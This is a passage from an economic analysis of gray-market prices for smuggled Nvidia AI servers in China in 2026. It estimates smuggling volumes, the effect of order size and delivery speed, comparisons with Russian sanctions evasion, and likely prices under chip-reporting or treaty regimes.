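**Global chip prices** rose in 2026, but not nearly enough to explain the increase in Chinese asking prices. Caulkins and Reuter describe two models of how a price increase at the source reaches the final buyer. In the additive model the final price rises by the same number of dollars, and in the multiplicative model by the same percentage. If the US price of a B300 server rose from $500,000 in late 2025 to $680,000 a year later, the additive model would explain $180,000 of the $2.4 million increase in the Chinese asking price and the multiplicative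 model $207,000, or 7% to 9% of the increase. Even a rise to $1.2 million, the highest US quote, would explain only about a third.

Rental prices lead to a similar answer. A B300 rented for $4.55 an hour in November 2025, according to The Business Times, and for 58% more a year later. If server prices in China had risen by the same percentage, a server there would have cost about $910,000.

Strong Chinese demand is a good explanation for the high prices, but it depends on the barrier to supply. In an open market, Chinese companies that wanted more chips would outbid buyers elsewhere, and prices would rise for everyone. Demand can raise prices in one country alone only if sellers can't freely ship more chips there. Enforcement limits the number of servers, and demand determines how much the last buyer will pay, so the rent results from both.

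**Chinese import limits** are harder to dismiss. The Chinese government restricts foreign chips to help domestic makers, and customs officials were holding H200s at the border in January. By late April, both governments had approved H200 exports, but Pan and colleagues found that none had been shipped because they still disagreed about the conditions. Their sources said this uncertainty was one reason for the B300's price, since buyers who can't get an H200 lawfully have to look for something else.

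Beijing's limits add a second barrier to the one created by US export controls, and the price gap reflects both. The limits were already in force when the B300's premium was low, so they probably explain less of the rise than US enforcement or demand. Still, anyone who judges US export controls by Shenzhen prices will overestimate the controls' effect, because Beijing's limits also raise those prices. If a large lawful shipment of H200s were soon followed by a fall in B300 prices, the fall would show how much Beijing's limits had contributed.

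### Whether the rent can last

High profits attract new smugglers, and enough of them would push the price back toward cost. In drug markets, according to Caulkins and Reuter, prices usually return to normal within a year or two of a spike, as suppliers change their methods or replace what they lost. Cocaine prices in the United States rose by 50% to 100% at the peak of a shortage that lasted about 18 months in 1989–90. Methamphetamine prices rose by 59% in 1995 and 44% in 1998. But heroin prices in Australia, which tripled in 2001, were still double their old level two years later.

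This may take longer for AI servers because a new smuggler has fewer places to buy them. Millions of farmers can grow opium, but one company designs the B300 and a few manufacturers build it into servers. LSD, which had very few producers, could be a closer parallel. Caulkins and Reuter find it credible that the LSD supply dried up around 2001 because a few producers went to prison.

Buyers can also adapt. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. President Trump has said the US might allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once a newer generation is out. A company that believes this has less reason to pay $3 million for a server whose price could collapse before it wears out.

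For now, the quoted price may not balance supply and demand. Caulkins and Reuter contrast the oil market of 2008, when motorists could always get fuel at a very high price, with the embargo of 1973, when sometimes there was none to buy. A Shenzhen reseller's statement that B300 servers had long been out of stock suggests a shortage more like that of 1973. If so, $3 million is the asking price for a server that dealers don't have in stock and would first have to find.

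### Costs beyond the sticker price

A gray-market buyer also has to pay for problems that the manufacturer would mostly handle for someone who buys openly. If anything, these costs make the high price more surprising, because a buyer who expects them should offer less.

Without Nvidia's support, broken servers go to independent workshops. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware review outlet GamersNexus, describes shops in China that salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of banned chips.

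Without repair prices, the cost of failures has to be guessed from the price of replacements. If 5% of accelerators fail each year and none can be repaired, an eight-chip server loses an average of 1.2 chips over three years. At $2.2 million per server, or $275,000 per chip, replacing them costs $330,000. Someone who bought openly would pay little or nothing for the same failures under warranty. Scarcity increases the replacement cost by raising the gray-market price.

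Late delivery costs less. Renting a substitute for eight weeks at the highest April rent in China would cost about $51,000, although rents have probably risen since. Fraud is potentially much worse. Adding the earlier assumption that one order in ten disappears with the buyer's money gives the following total:

| Cost of one server over three years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price | $2,200,000 |
| Money lost on failed orders | $244,000 |
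| Renting during an eight-week delay | $51,000 |
| Replacing failed chips | $330,000 |
| Total | $2,825,000 |

The buyer in this example pays 5.1 times the baseline price instead of 4. If repair shops fixed half of the failed chips for a small fee, that would fall to about 4.8 times.

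## How does the premium change with the size and speed of the purchase?

In 2024, brokers charged about $50,000 per smuggled H100 whether the customer wanted 2,000 or 4,800, so there is little sign that quantity changes the price much for orders of that size. But an order for 100,000 B300s would equal about half of the AI hardware that smugglers brought into China in 2025, and under the assumptions below it would raise the price by 17% to 131%. Spreading the order over a year or more should reduce the increase, but the buyer then pays for chips that sit idle, and in 2026 the later chips also cost far more than the first ones.

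### How many chips smugglers move

Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on sales inside China.

Epoch AI's diversion calculation starts with cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or reporters allege that chips were diverted or went missing. These cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 90% of them from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. To allow for chips that may never have reached China, Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported but that did not turn up in its data centers. It also subtracts about 20% for inaccurate reporting, then scales the total up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

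A hand calculation using the middle of each range gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents after the first discount and 153,000 after the second. If investigators and journalists find a quarter of the trade, which is Epoch AI's central guess, the total is about 610,000, compared with the simulation's median of 530,000. The guess of a quarter is based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it affects the result more than any other input. A detection rate of 10% would give a total of 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give 190,000.

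The resale calculation multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. The assumed ranges for 2024 are 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which gives a total of 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks 18% of chips bypass vendors, and including those raises the total to 144,000. For both years together, the resale median is 700,000 H100-equivalents. The upper bound is 2.3 million because a few very large vendors could outweigh all the others.

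Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, covered 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, added a simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's comparison converts all three to the same units:

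| H100-equivalents | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Total | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

ChinaTalk's total is 37,000 more than the sum of the first two medians because ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as a full H100. CNAS assumed that about a third of them were A100s, while Epoch AI puts the A100 share for 2024 at about 17%. For 2025, most of the disagreement is about the share of Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI puts at roughly half.

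The three estimates agree to within a factor of two, but they are far from independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. All three are also sensitive to the latest news. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later median for that year is 11 times as high.

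Customs records provide a check that doesn't rely on vendors or indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an analysis in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Malaysia alone would then account for between a fifth and a quarter of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for those two years. The gap could have other causes, such as officials recording the goods incorrectly.

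Nvidia considers the trade negligible. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. When The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled chips, Nvidia said such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). More recently the company called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

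Two guilty pleas make the denial of any diversion hard to maintain. The "drop in the bucket" claim is easier to defend, since 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, though they would be about a third of China's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also casts doubt on whether smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest US cloud companies.

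### From single servers to front firms

Many transactions are small. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. It also identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one H100 server.

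Ordinary commercial orders are larger. One vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies bought 200 to 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. When Grunewald and Fist searched Chinese online marketplaces that December, server sellers who disclosed their stock claimed to have about 1,200 chips on average, though some of those listings were probably fake.

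The largest brokered deals of known size are for 2,400 and 4,800 H100s. Only the alleged front firms operate on a larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro case involved about 80,000 chips. A broker's price of $400,000 per server would imply 50,000, but Epoch AI assumes the buyer paid much less per server.

| Type of purchase | Chips | Purchases needed for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
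| One server | 8 | 12,500 |
| Ordinary order | 200–300 | 330–500 |
| Largest single order described to the New York Times | 2,000 | 50 |
| Largest brokered deal | 4,800 | 21 |
| Alleged Supermicro channel, over two years | about 80,000 | 1.25 |

In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport and valued the AI chips in them at about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). An order for 100,000 B300s would take about 170 shipments of that size.

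### Two markups and no trend

Epoch AI's case table gives both the broker's cost and the final price for two deals. In one, a broker bought about 2,000 chips for roughly $50 million and resold them for $103 million, a markup of 106%. In the other, 4,800 chips cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. It would be easy to conclude that larger buyers get a much better deal, but the price per chip tells a different story:

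| Chips | Broker's cost per chip | Buyer's price per chip | Markup | Premium over $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2,000 | $25,000 | $51,500 | 106% | 47% |
| 2,400 | unknown | $50,000 | unknown | 43% |
| 4,800 | $37,500 | $47,900 | 28% | 37% |

The buyers paid almost the same, but the markups differ because one broker seems to have paid $25,000 per chip and the other $37,500. The lower cost is well below the usual H100 price of about $35,000, so either that broker had an unusually good source or the $50 million figure is too low.

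The buyers' prices fall slightly as the orders get larger, by 7% from the smallest to the largest. That could be a bulk discount, but the first order's size is a round number and may be approximate. If the broker actually sold 2,150 chips, the price per chip was the same as in the largest deal. Two or three deals with different brokers, different dates and perhaps different servers can't establish a trend in either direction.

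These deals are more useful as evidence of prices in 2024, for which there is little other data. They suggest a premium of roughly 40% on smuggled H100s. The true figure may be somewhat lower because the buyers paid for whole servers, while the $35,000 baseline is for the chip alone.

There are good reasons to expect some discount for orders in the thousands. Grunewald and Fist think buyers who negotiate directly with suppliers further up the chain probably get lower prices and more reliable deliveries. Handling costs also fall. In Grunewald and Aird's 2023 cost model, a front firm spends about $4,100 less per chip than a group of shell companies, or about $33,000 less per server. But at late-2026 prices of around $2.2 million per server, a 1.5% price increase would cancel that saving.

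### Why one server's price doesn't apply to 100,000 chips

A supply curve shows how much sellers will deliver at each price. Among people who could bring a server into China, someone with one already in a Shenzhen warehouse would accept a relatively low price. Brokers who would have to find a new supplier would want more, and others would take the risk only for a very large profit. A customer who wants one server can buy from the lowest-priced seller available, but a customer who wants 12,500 also has to buy from much more expensive sellers, and the lower-priced sellers will soon ask for the higher price as well.

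Multiplying the quoted price by 12,500 therefore gives too low a total. How much too low depends on the price elasticity of supply, *s*, the percentage by which the quantity supplied grows when the price rises by 1%. If the market normally handles a quantity Q and a new customer adds an order of size D, the price rises by a factor of

(1 + D/Q)^(1/*s*)

as long as everyone else keeps buying as much as before.

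Suppose the new customer wants 100,000 B300s within a year. One B300 is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so the order is for about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, so D/Q is about 0.52.

Some other buyers would drop out as the price rose, so assuming that they don't react overstates the premium. The last column below assumes that their demand falls by about 1% for each 1% increase in price. All the elasticities are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for this market.

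| Assumed supply elasticity | Price rise if other buyers don't cut back | Price rise if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 131% | 46% |
| 1 | 52% | 29% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% |

If a smuggled B300 server starts at 4 times the US price, these increases would raise that to between 4.7 and 9.2 times. With no extra supply, the new customer could get its chips only by outbidding other Chinese companies. The price would then have to rise by 109% for them to give up 250,000 H100-equivalents.

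The size of the market adds as much uncertainty as the elasticity. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 runs from 189,000 to 1.29 million H100-equivalents, so the order could be 19% to 132% of a year's supply. With an elasticity of 1 and no cutbacks by other buyers, the price would rise by the same percentage. The market may have shrunk since 2025. Epoch AI noted in April that the disruption of several large operations could reduce the flow of chips, and no one has published an estimate for 2026.

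Past volumes and prices suggest that the top row of the table is the most realistic of the three for an urgent order in late 2026. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggled capacity tripled between 2024 and 2025 and the number of chips rose by about two-thirds, yet the premium in late 2025 was probably lower than in 2024. Supply therefore seems to have been quite elastic over a year, before the crackdown. In 2026 prices more than quadrupled and dealers still ran out of stock, which suggests that supply responds slowly over a few months or that enforcement has made it much less elastic.

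The table also assumes that the customer pays the final, highest price for every chip. A customer who buys in many small lots would get the first chips near the old price. With an elasticity of 1, the average increase would then be 26% instead of 52%. Sellers who hear about a very large buyer will probably raise their prices early, so the real average is likely to be between the two.

A front firm that buys directly from server makers is outside this market and pays roughly the baseline price however many servers it orders. Its limits are how many servers the makers will allocate to it and how long it can operate before someone investigates.

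### What immediate delivery costs

Delivery has usually taken weeks. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 arrived within weeks rather than months. Chips were still easy to get in mid-2025, when a distributor quoted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* said "There's no shortage". Sellers of B300 servers quoted delivery times of 8 to 12 weeks in August 2026 and 4 to 8 weeks in September.

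By December, the quickest deliveries may have been outside China. Shenzhen dealers had run out of B300s, while a Chinese reseller claimed to have servers in Malaysia ready to ship to Russian customers, according to *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026).

The September prices are the best evidence of what buyers pay for faster delivery. A customer who couldn't wait for delivery under the 10.3-million-yuan contract paid at least 4.7 million yuan (about $700,000) more to get the server roughly six weeks earlier.

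At the late-November market rate of $10.85 per chip-hour, renting eight B300s for six weeks costs about $87,000, an eighth of the $700,000 difference. Buyers must therefore be paying most of the difference for something besides six weeks of computing, presumably the certainty of getting a server at all.

The contract's penalties should have provided much of that certainty. If the seller resold the server, the buyer could have used the refund and the penalty of about 3.1 million yuan to buy another. The net cost would have been 11.9 million at a price of 15 million, or 13.9 million at the October price of 17 million. On paper, waiting was cheaper than paying 15 million for immediate delivery, even if the seller was certain to default.

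So either buyers didn't expect to collect the refund, or few of them paid 15 million. Suppose a buyer pays in full in advance and gets nothing back if the deal fails. At a failure rate of about 27%, waiting and buying immediately would cost the same on average. Total losses could be that common, but inflated asking prices probably explain part of the gap.

### How long it takes to gather a cluster

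The fastest well-documented sales took place in mid-2025. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* cites a Financial Times finding that smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after the US tightened controls. According to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025), distributors began selling B200s in May, and the $1 billion total is based on contracts. Epoch AI converts that total to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 8,000 chips a month, slightly over half of them B200s.

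The Supermicro indictment implies a similar rate. It alleges that $510 million worth of servers went to China in April and May 2025, which at $31,000 per chip is about 8,000 chips a month. Epoch AI points out that the two totals may include some of the same chips, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report of a slower case, in which nearly 9,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months, or about 1,500 a month.

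The next table applies these rates to B300s. The first two rows convert H100-equivalents at 2.5 per B300 and assume, very generously, that one customer gets every chip.

| Rate | B300s per month | Time for 10,000 | Time for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smuggling into China in 2025 (Epoch AI's median) | 16,000 | 3 weeks | 6 months |
| The $1 billion of sales in mid-2025 | 5,900 | 7 weeks | 17 months |
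| Ten orders of 250 chips each month | 2,500 | 4 months | 40 months |
| The reported route through India to Russia | 1,500 | 7 months | 67 months |

At any of these rates, a customer could acquire 10,000 B300s in less than a year. Acquiring 100,000 would take almost a year and a half, even for a customer who got all the chips covered by the Financial Times' figure. At the slowest rate, the first chips for the larger cluster would be more than five years old when the last ones arrived.

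### The cost of idle and aging chips

If chips arrive at a steady rate and training can't start until the last one arrives, the average chip sits idle for half the gathering period. Each idle year costs the buyer 34% of the server's price, 25% in lost useful life and 9% in interest. This assumes that a server has a useful life of four years and that the buyer's capital costs 9% a year, the rate at which the cloud company IREN borrowed to build for customers with weaker credit.

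| Time to gather the cluster | Idle cost, share of price paid | Idle cost, share of US price, if the buyer paid 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4% | 17% |
| 6 months | 9% | 34% |
| 12 months | 17% | 68% |
| 24 months | 34% | 136% |

A high purchase price makes delay more expensive, as the last column shows. A buyer who takes a year to gather smuggled servers loses about two-thirds of what an open buyer would pay for the same machines, just by leaving them idle.

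A server bought for $2.2 million costs its owner about $62,000 for each month it sits idle. The owner can recover some of this by using the chips that arrive early for smaller experiments or by renting them out. The highest rent reported in China in April, $27,700 a month, would cover less than half of the monthly cost, though rents have risen since.

The table is too pessimistic in assuming that hardware steadily loses value. In a closed market it can gain value, as the A100 prices reported by Tom's Hardware show. Anyone who had bought B300s at late-2025 prices and stored them unused could have sold them at a large profit.

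But a higher resale price doesn't help a developer who wants to train a competitive model. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continues for the 17 months in the earlier example, quarterly sales will be about 3.7 times as large by the time the cluster is complete. A cluster equal to 5% of quarterly sales when the buying began would equal less than 1.4% by the end.

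### Buying quickly or slowly

The September prices allow a comparison between two customers who want the same number of servers. One pays the asking price for immediate delivery. The other signs contracts for later delivery and receives the servers evenly over a year, at an unchanged price.

| Cost per server | Immediate delivery | Spread over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $2,240,000 | $1,540,000 |
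| Lost useful life | – | $192,500 |
| Interest while idle | – | $69,300 |
| Total | $2,240,000 | $1,801,800 |
| Multiple of the US price of $550,000 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The slow customer pays about 20% less. For a large order the saving could be larger, because buying everything at once would push up the price. But the example leaves out the risk of failed deliveries, and it depends on prices staying the same. A steady price rise of about 49% over the year would cancel the saving.

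A buyer who waits for a lower premium can still pay more if prices rise in the meantime. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that a B300 server cost $3 million to $3.4 million in late November 2026, up from $2 million two months earlier. These were asking prices, but a buyer who waited those two months would have saved money only if contract prices had risen far less.

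The same pattern holds over the whole year. A customer who bought a fifth of its servers in late 2025 and a fifth each in April, June, September and November 2026 would have faced an average asking price of about $1.6 million per server. Buying them all in late 2025 would have cost about $575,000 per server, if sellers could have delivered that many at once.

Buying slowly works much better when prices fall. If the September contract price dropped steadily by half over the next year, the average purchase would cost about $1.16 million, and the total, with idle costs, would be about $1.35 million. That is 40% less than the immediate buyer paid, and the immediate buyer would also own servers worth far less than they cost.

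## Do gray-market prices in China apply to developers elsewhere?

Gray-market prices in China don't apply to most developers elsewhere. In late 2026, a smuggled B300 server cost about four times the US price because Chinese buyers were shut out of a market that was open in neighboring countries. Brokers could buy servers abroad at the ordinary price, and anyone could legally resell a server once it was in China. At least one of these conditions is different in each of the settings below.

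| Setting | Scarcity rent | Handling cost | Legal risk | The Chinese price is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on open sale, but large purchases or runs must be reported | None | Similar or lower | Small, mostly the buyer's | Far too high |
| An agreement that caps or registers chips everywhere | Possibly larger | Higher | Higher, in every country | Probably too low under a cap on chips |
| A state that buys for itself | Only if it buys from brokers | Similar | Falls on people abroad | Too high if the state has its own supply route |

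### What Russia has paid since 2022

Russia provides a second case with measured prices. Western countries and their partners have barred exports of chips and other goods with military uses to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but China, Turkey and the countries of Central Asia have not joined them. Customs records give the value of each shipment and its weight or number of items, and economists divide the value by the quantity to estimate a price. *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) reports that the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell 13%, so the average price doubled. This method can't distinguish a higher price for the same bearings from a switch to more expensive ones.

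That example comes from the Bank of Finland study *From sanctions to price surges* (2025), in which Korhonen and Simola compared price changes for sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion, then looked at China and Turkey separately. In *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), Emlinger and Lefebvre examined how much more each product's price rose for Russia than for other countries buying it from the same exporter.

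*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses records of individual shipments through Russian customs to compare Western brands with brands from neutral countries, within the same product and month. The most recent estimates come from *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), which covers 50 types of "common high priority" goods, the ones Russia's weapons makers need most.

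| Goods and comparison | Markup | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned goods from China, price rise from 2021 to 2024 | 87% | Ma |
| High-priority goods from countries without sanctions, extra price rise since the invasion | 122% | Emlinger and Lefebvre |
| Dual-use goods under Western brands, extra price rise over neutral brands | 19% | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| High-priority goods from China, compared with what China's other customers paid in 2025 | about 300% | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
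| High-priority goods from all suppliers, compared with world prices | under 50% for most of the war | Risinger and Hilgenstock |

The first three rows are price increases and the last two are price levels, which explains part of the spread. In 2021, Russia already paid China more than other customers did, so sanctions did not cause the whole 300%.

News reports also disagree about what to compare the 87% with. Ma compares it with a 9% rise for sanctioned goods from other countries, while The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) describes the 9% as the rise for similar goods shipped to other countries. The second reading is more plausible, because the same study found increases of 25% to 55% for Turkish goods. On that reading, prices for Russia rose 72% relative to prices for other buyers. If the ratio between the two rose 72% to reach 4, it started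 at about 2.3, so the Finnish and Ukrainian figures are compatible if Russia was already paying China more than double what other buyers paid before the war.

*The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026), a later summary of the research, puts the extra price rise at 40% to 60% for sanctioned goods from China and about 100% for those from Central Asia. Russian companies also said in surveys that the substitutes were often lower quality, so the markup for equivalent goods was probably higher.

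These averages cover bearings, antennas and machine tools as well as chips. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that integrated circuits had one of the smallest premiums on goods from China, while the premium on computer-controlled machine tools settled near 300%. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the total weight of chips delivered to Russia had probably fallen since 2021, which could mean Russia was paying more per chip or buying a different mix of chips.

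Prices for ordinary chips are a poor guide to accelerator prices anyway, because many distributors sell the cheap processors and memory that go into missiles, but few companies build AI servers. The only Russian price for accelerators comes from shipments by the Indian pharmaceutical company mentioned earlier. According to TechSpot, it exported 1,111 Dell servers to two Russian trading companies between April and August 2024, at an average price of about $260,000 per server. At least 998 of them contained H100s.

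The $260,000 price for each server sent from India to Russia shows no premium, since eight H100s alone usually cost about $280,000. Chinese buyers were paying around $400,000 for a similar machine that year. But $260,000 may be the value declared when the servers left India. The trading companies could have added any markup when they sold the servers inside Russia, and no one has published those prices.

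**Middlemen's costs and sellers' margins.** Emlinger and Lefebvre's estimates allow a rough split of the 122% increase. For high-priority goods from countries without sanctions, exporters raised their own prices by about 45%, and the ratio of the price at Russia's border to the exporter's price rose by 53%. Together, these compound to roughly 122% (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22).

Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the 53% to transport and insurance, which seems too much for small electronic parts. If freight and insurance had cost 5% of the exporter's price before the war, they would now cost about 61%. Some of the increase may instead be profit for traders who resold the goods along the way, or may result from the two countries recording the same shipment differently.

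Chupilkin and colleagues' comparison comes closer to isolating how much an indirect route adds to the price. Western-branded goods cost 20% to 25% more at the Russian border than they otherwise would have. The increase was about 6% for brands whose owners largely kept doing business in Russia and 34% for those whose owners had withdrawn. Prices of unsanctioned Western goods rose by 17%, almost as much as those of dual-use goods, so the markup seems to come mostly from buying through intermediaries rather than from the ban itself.

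Competition probably helped keep that markup down. Many new firms began importing Western brands, and the extra cost leveled off by mid-2023. The premium Russia paid China kept rising as Russia came to depend more on Chinese suppliers.

In 2024 and mid-2025, Chinese buyers of smuggled accelerators paid premiums of about 40% to 50%, within the range of the Russian estimates. Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charged. The Russian data show no rise comparable to the one in Shenzhen in 2026. The premium on Chinese goods did not rise immediately when a US order in December 2023 threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry.

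### Open sale with a duty to report

Suppose a country lets anyone buy accelerators but requires buyers to report large purchases. A developer who wants to avoid reporting would pay extra only to hide the purchase. The developer can buy from the same sellers as everyone else, so there is no scarcity rent. The chips also don't have to cross a closed border, so the developer avoids the cost of replacing seized shipments that was included in the earlier break-even example.

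The 2023 model by Grunewald and Aird gives an upper estimate of that cost, because it also includes getting the chips into China. A discount for large orders can matter more than the expenses in the model. If a large open buyer gets 10% off a $550,000 server, the costs compare as follows:

| Cost per B300 server | Open buyer | Many shell companies | One front firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $495,000 | $550,000 | $495,000 |
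| Cost of hiding the buyer | – | $37,600 | $4,600 |
| Total | $495,000 | $587,600 | $499,600 |
| Premium | – | 19% | 1% |

The front firm's figure holds only if its own data center pays for itself. If it doesn't, the premium could approach the 27% calculated earlier for a firm whose spare chips earn nothing.

A seller that also has a duty to report might charge for staying silent. If it sells 100 servers and expects a 10% chance of a $5 million fine, it would want an extra $5,000 per server, or about 1% of the price. It can't charge much more as long as the buyer can go to other sellers who don't know it has anything to hide.

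The size of the order also affects the price much less outside China. An order for 100,000 B300s equals about half of what smugglers brought into China in 2025, but only about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of that year. A buyer with access to the world market would still have to wait for delivery, but wouldn't have to outbid half of China's gray-market customers.

If the law requires developers to report training runs rather than purchases, as the EU AI Act does, they have no reason to hide a purchase and pay no premium for it. A developer that splits a rental among many providers would pay a premium of at most 29%, as estimated earlier, plus the extra price of short contracts if it would otherwise have signed a long one. The Chinese ratio of 4 is far too high for all these cases, and most of the estimates are between 1 and 1.3.

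### An agreement that covers every country

Smugglers can supply China and Russia because chips are sold openly in other countries. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Trade Sanctions* that about two-thirds of the increase in Russia's imports of sanctioned products from friendly countries consisted of goods made in the sanctioning countries. An international agreement that included nearly every country would close that source, and no gray market with published prices has operated under such conditions.

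The effect on prices depends on what must be registered under the agreement. Grunewald and Aird propose a US registry that would require exporters to report sales of high-performance AI chips and the computers that contain them. BIS would keep a central list of the owners outside the United States and could use it to choose chips for random inspection. Chips that never leave the United States would not be on the list.

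Proposals for international agreements go further. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls for monitoring the chip supply chain so that no one could build up a large stock of untracked chips. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Governments would have to move these chips to declared sites, where inspectors could monitor them. They would also have to track new chips from production onward. A single B300 server has about as much computing power as 20 H100s, so it would be over the limit.

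Under **registration without a cap**, anyone willing to register can buy chips at the ordinary price. A buyer who won't register needs to find an unregistered chip, or an owner willing to let a registered one disappear. That owner may have much more to lose than a broker in Malaysia does today.

Suppose an operator with 1,250 servers secretly sells ten of them and sees a 10% chance of losing the rest. At $550,000 per server, the expected loss is $68 million, so the operator would want a premium of $6.8 million for each server sold, on top of the server's own value. That premium alone is more than twice the highest asking price in Shenzhen. If the operator saw only a 1% chance, the premium would be about $680,000 per server.

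**A cap on the number of chips** makes lawful buyers pay a scarcity rent too, much like the import licenses that Krueger studied. The ratio of hidden to lawful prices then becomes misleading. If a cap doubled the lawful price of a B300 server to $1.1 million and a hidden one cost $3.3 million, the ratio would be 3. That is lower than in Shenzhen, although the hidden buyer would pay 50% more than the $2.2 million estimated for China.

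Existing chips that were never registered could keep prices lower at first. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a new register missed 1% of them, that would be 220,000, nearly half as many as smugglers brought into China that year. The owners could sell them without removing anything from a declared site. This supply would shrink as the chips aged or failed, and it would contain few of the newest models.

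A cap on training runs rather than chips could lower prices. Data centers that could no longer use all their capacity would have spare servers to sell, as some did after the remote-access rule of November 2026. Chinese gray-market prices are therefore probably lower than prices would be under a long-lasting worldwide cap on chips, but they could be higher than prices in the first years of that cap or under a cap only on training.

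### A state that buys for itself

A government that wants chips for its own use can protect its buyers, at least while they stay in the country. It still has to pay for shipments that other countries seize and for the risk to brokers and front firms abroad. In the earlier break-even example, a delivered server cost $787,600, including $62,500 to compensate people for the risk of prison. If everyone involved worked from the buyer's country, the cost would fall to $725,100, a premium of 32%.

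That estimate assumes the state runs the operation and pays no profit to anyone else. A ministry that buys from brokers in Shenzhen has no obvious way to avoid the market price, and a large order would raise it. In procurement records that C4ADS collected, Chinese universities and institutes paid an average of about $30,000 per restricted chip. This is close to the usual price of an H100, but the average may include older, cheaper chips.

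Russia's experience with machine tools suggests that a state with few suppliers can pay a high price even without smugglers. Before the war, Russia bought most of its machine tools from Western countries and their partners, and it paid only a modest premium for Chinese ones. Risinger and Hilgenstock attribute the later premium of about 300% to a lack of alternatives and to orders too small to give Russia bargaining power. A state that could get accelerators from only one foreign supplier might be in the same position.

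Even a state with its own supply route gives up potential resale profit when it uses the chips itself. If it obtains a B300 server for $725,100 in a country where dealers charge $2.2 million, that profit would be almost $1.5 million. The state's budget should use the lower price, but the server's value to other buyers in the country is the higher one.

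## How much would the premium add to a frontier-scale training run?

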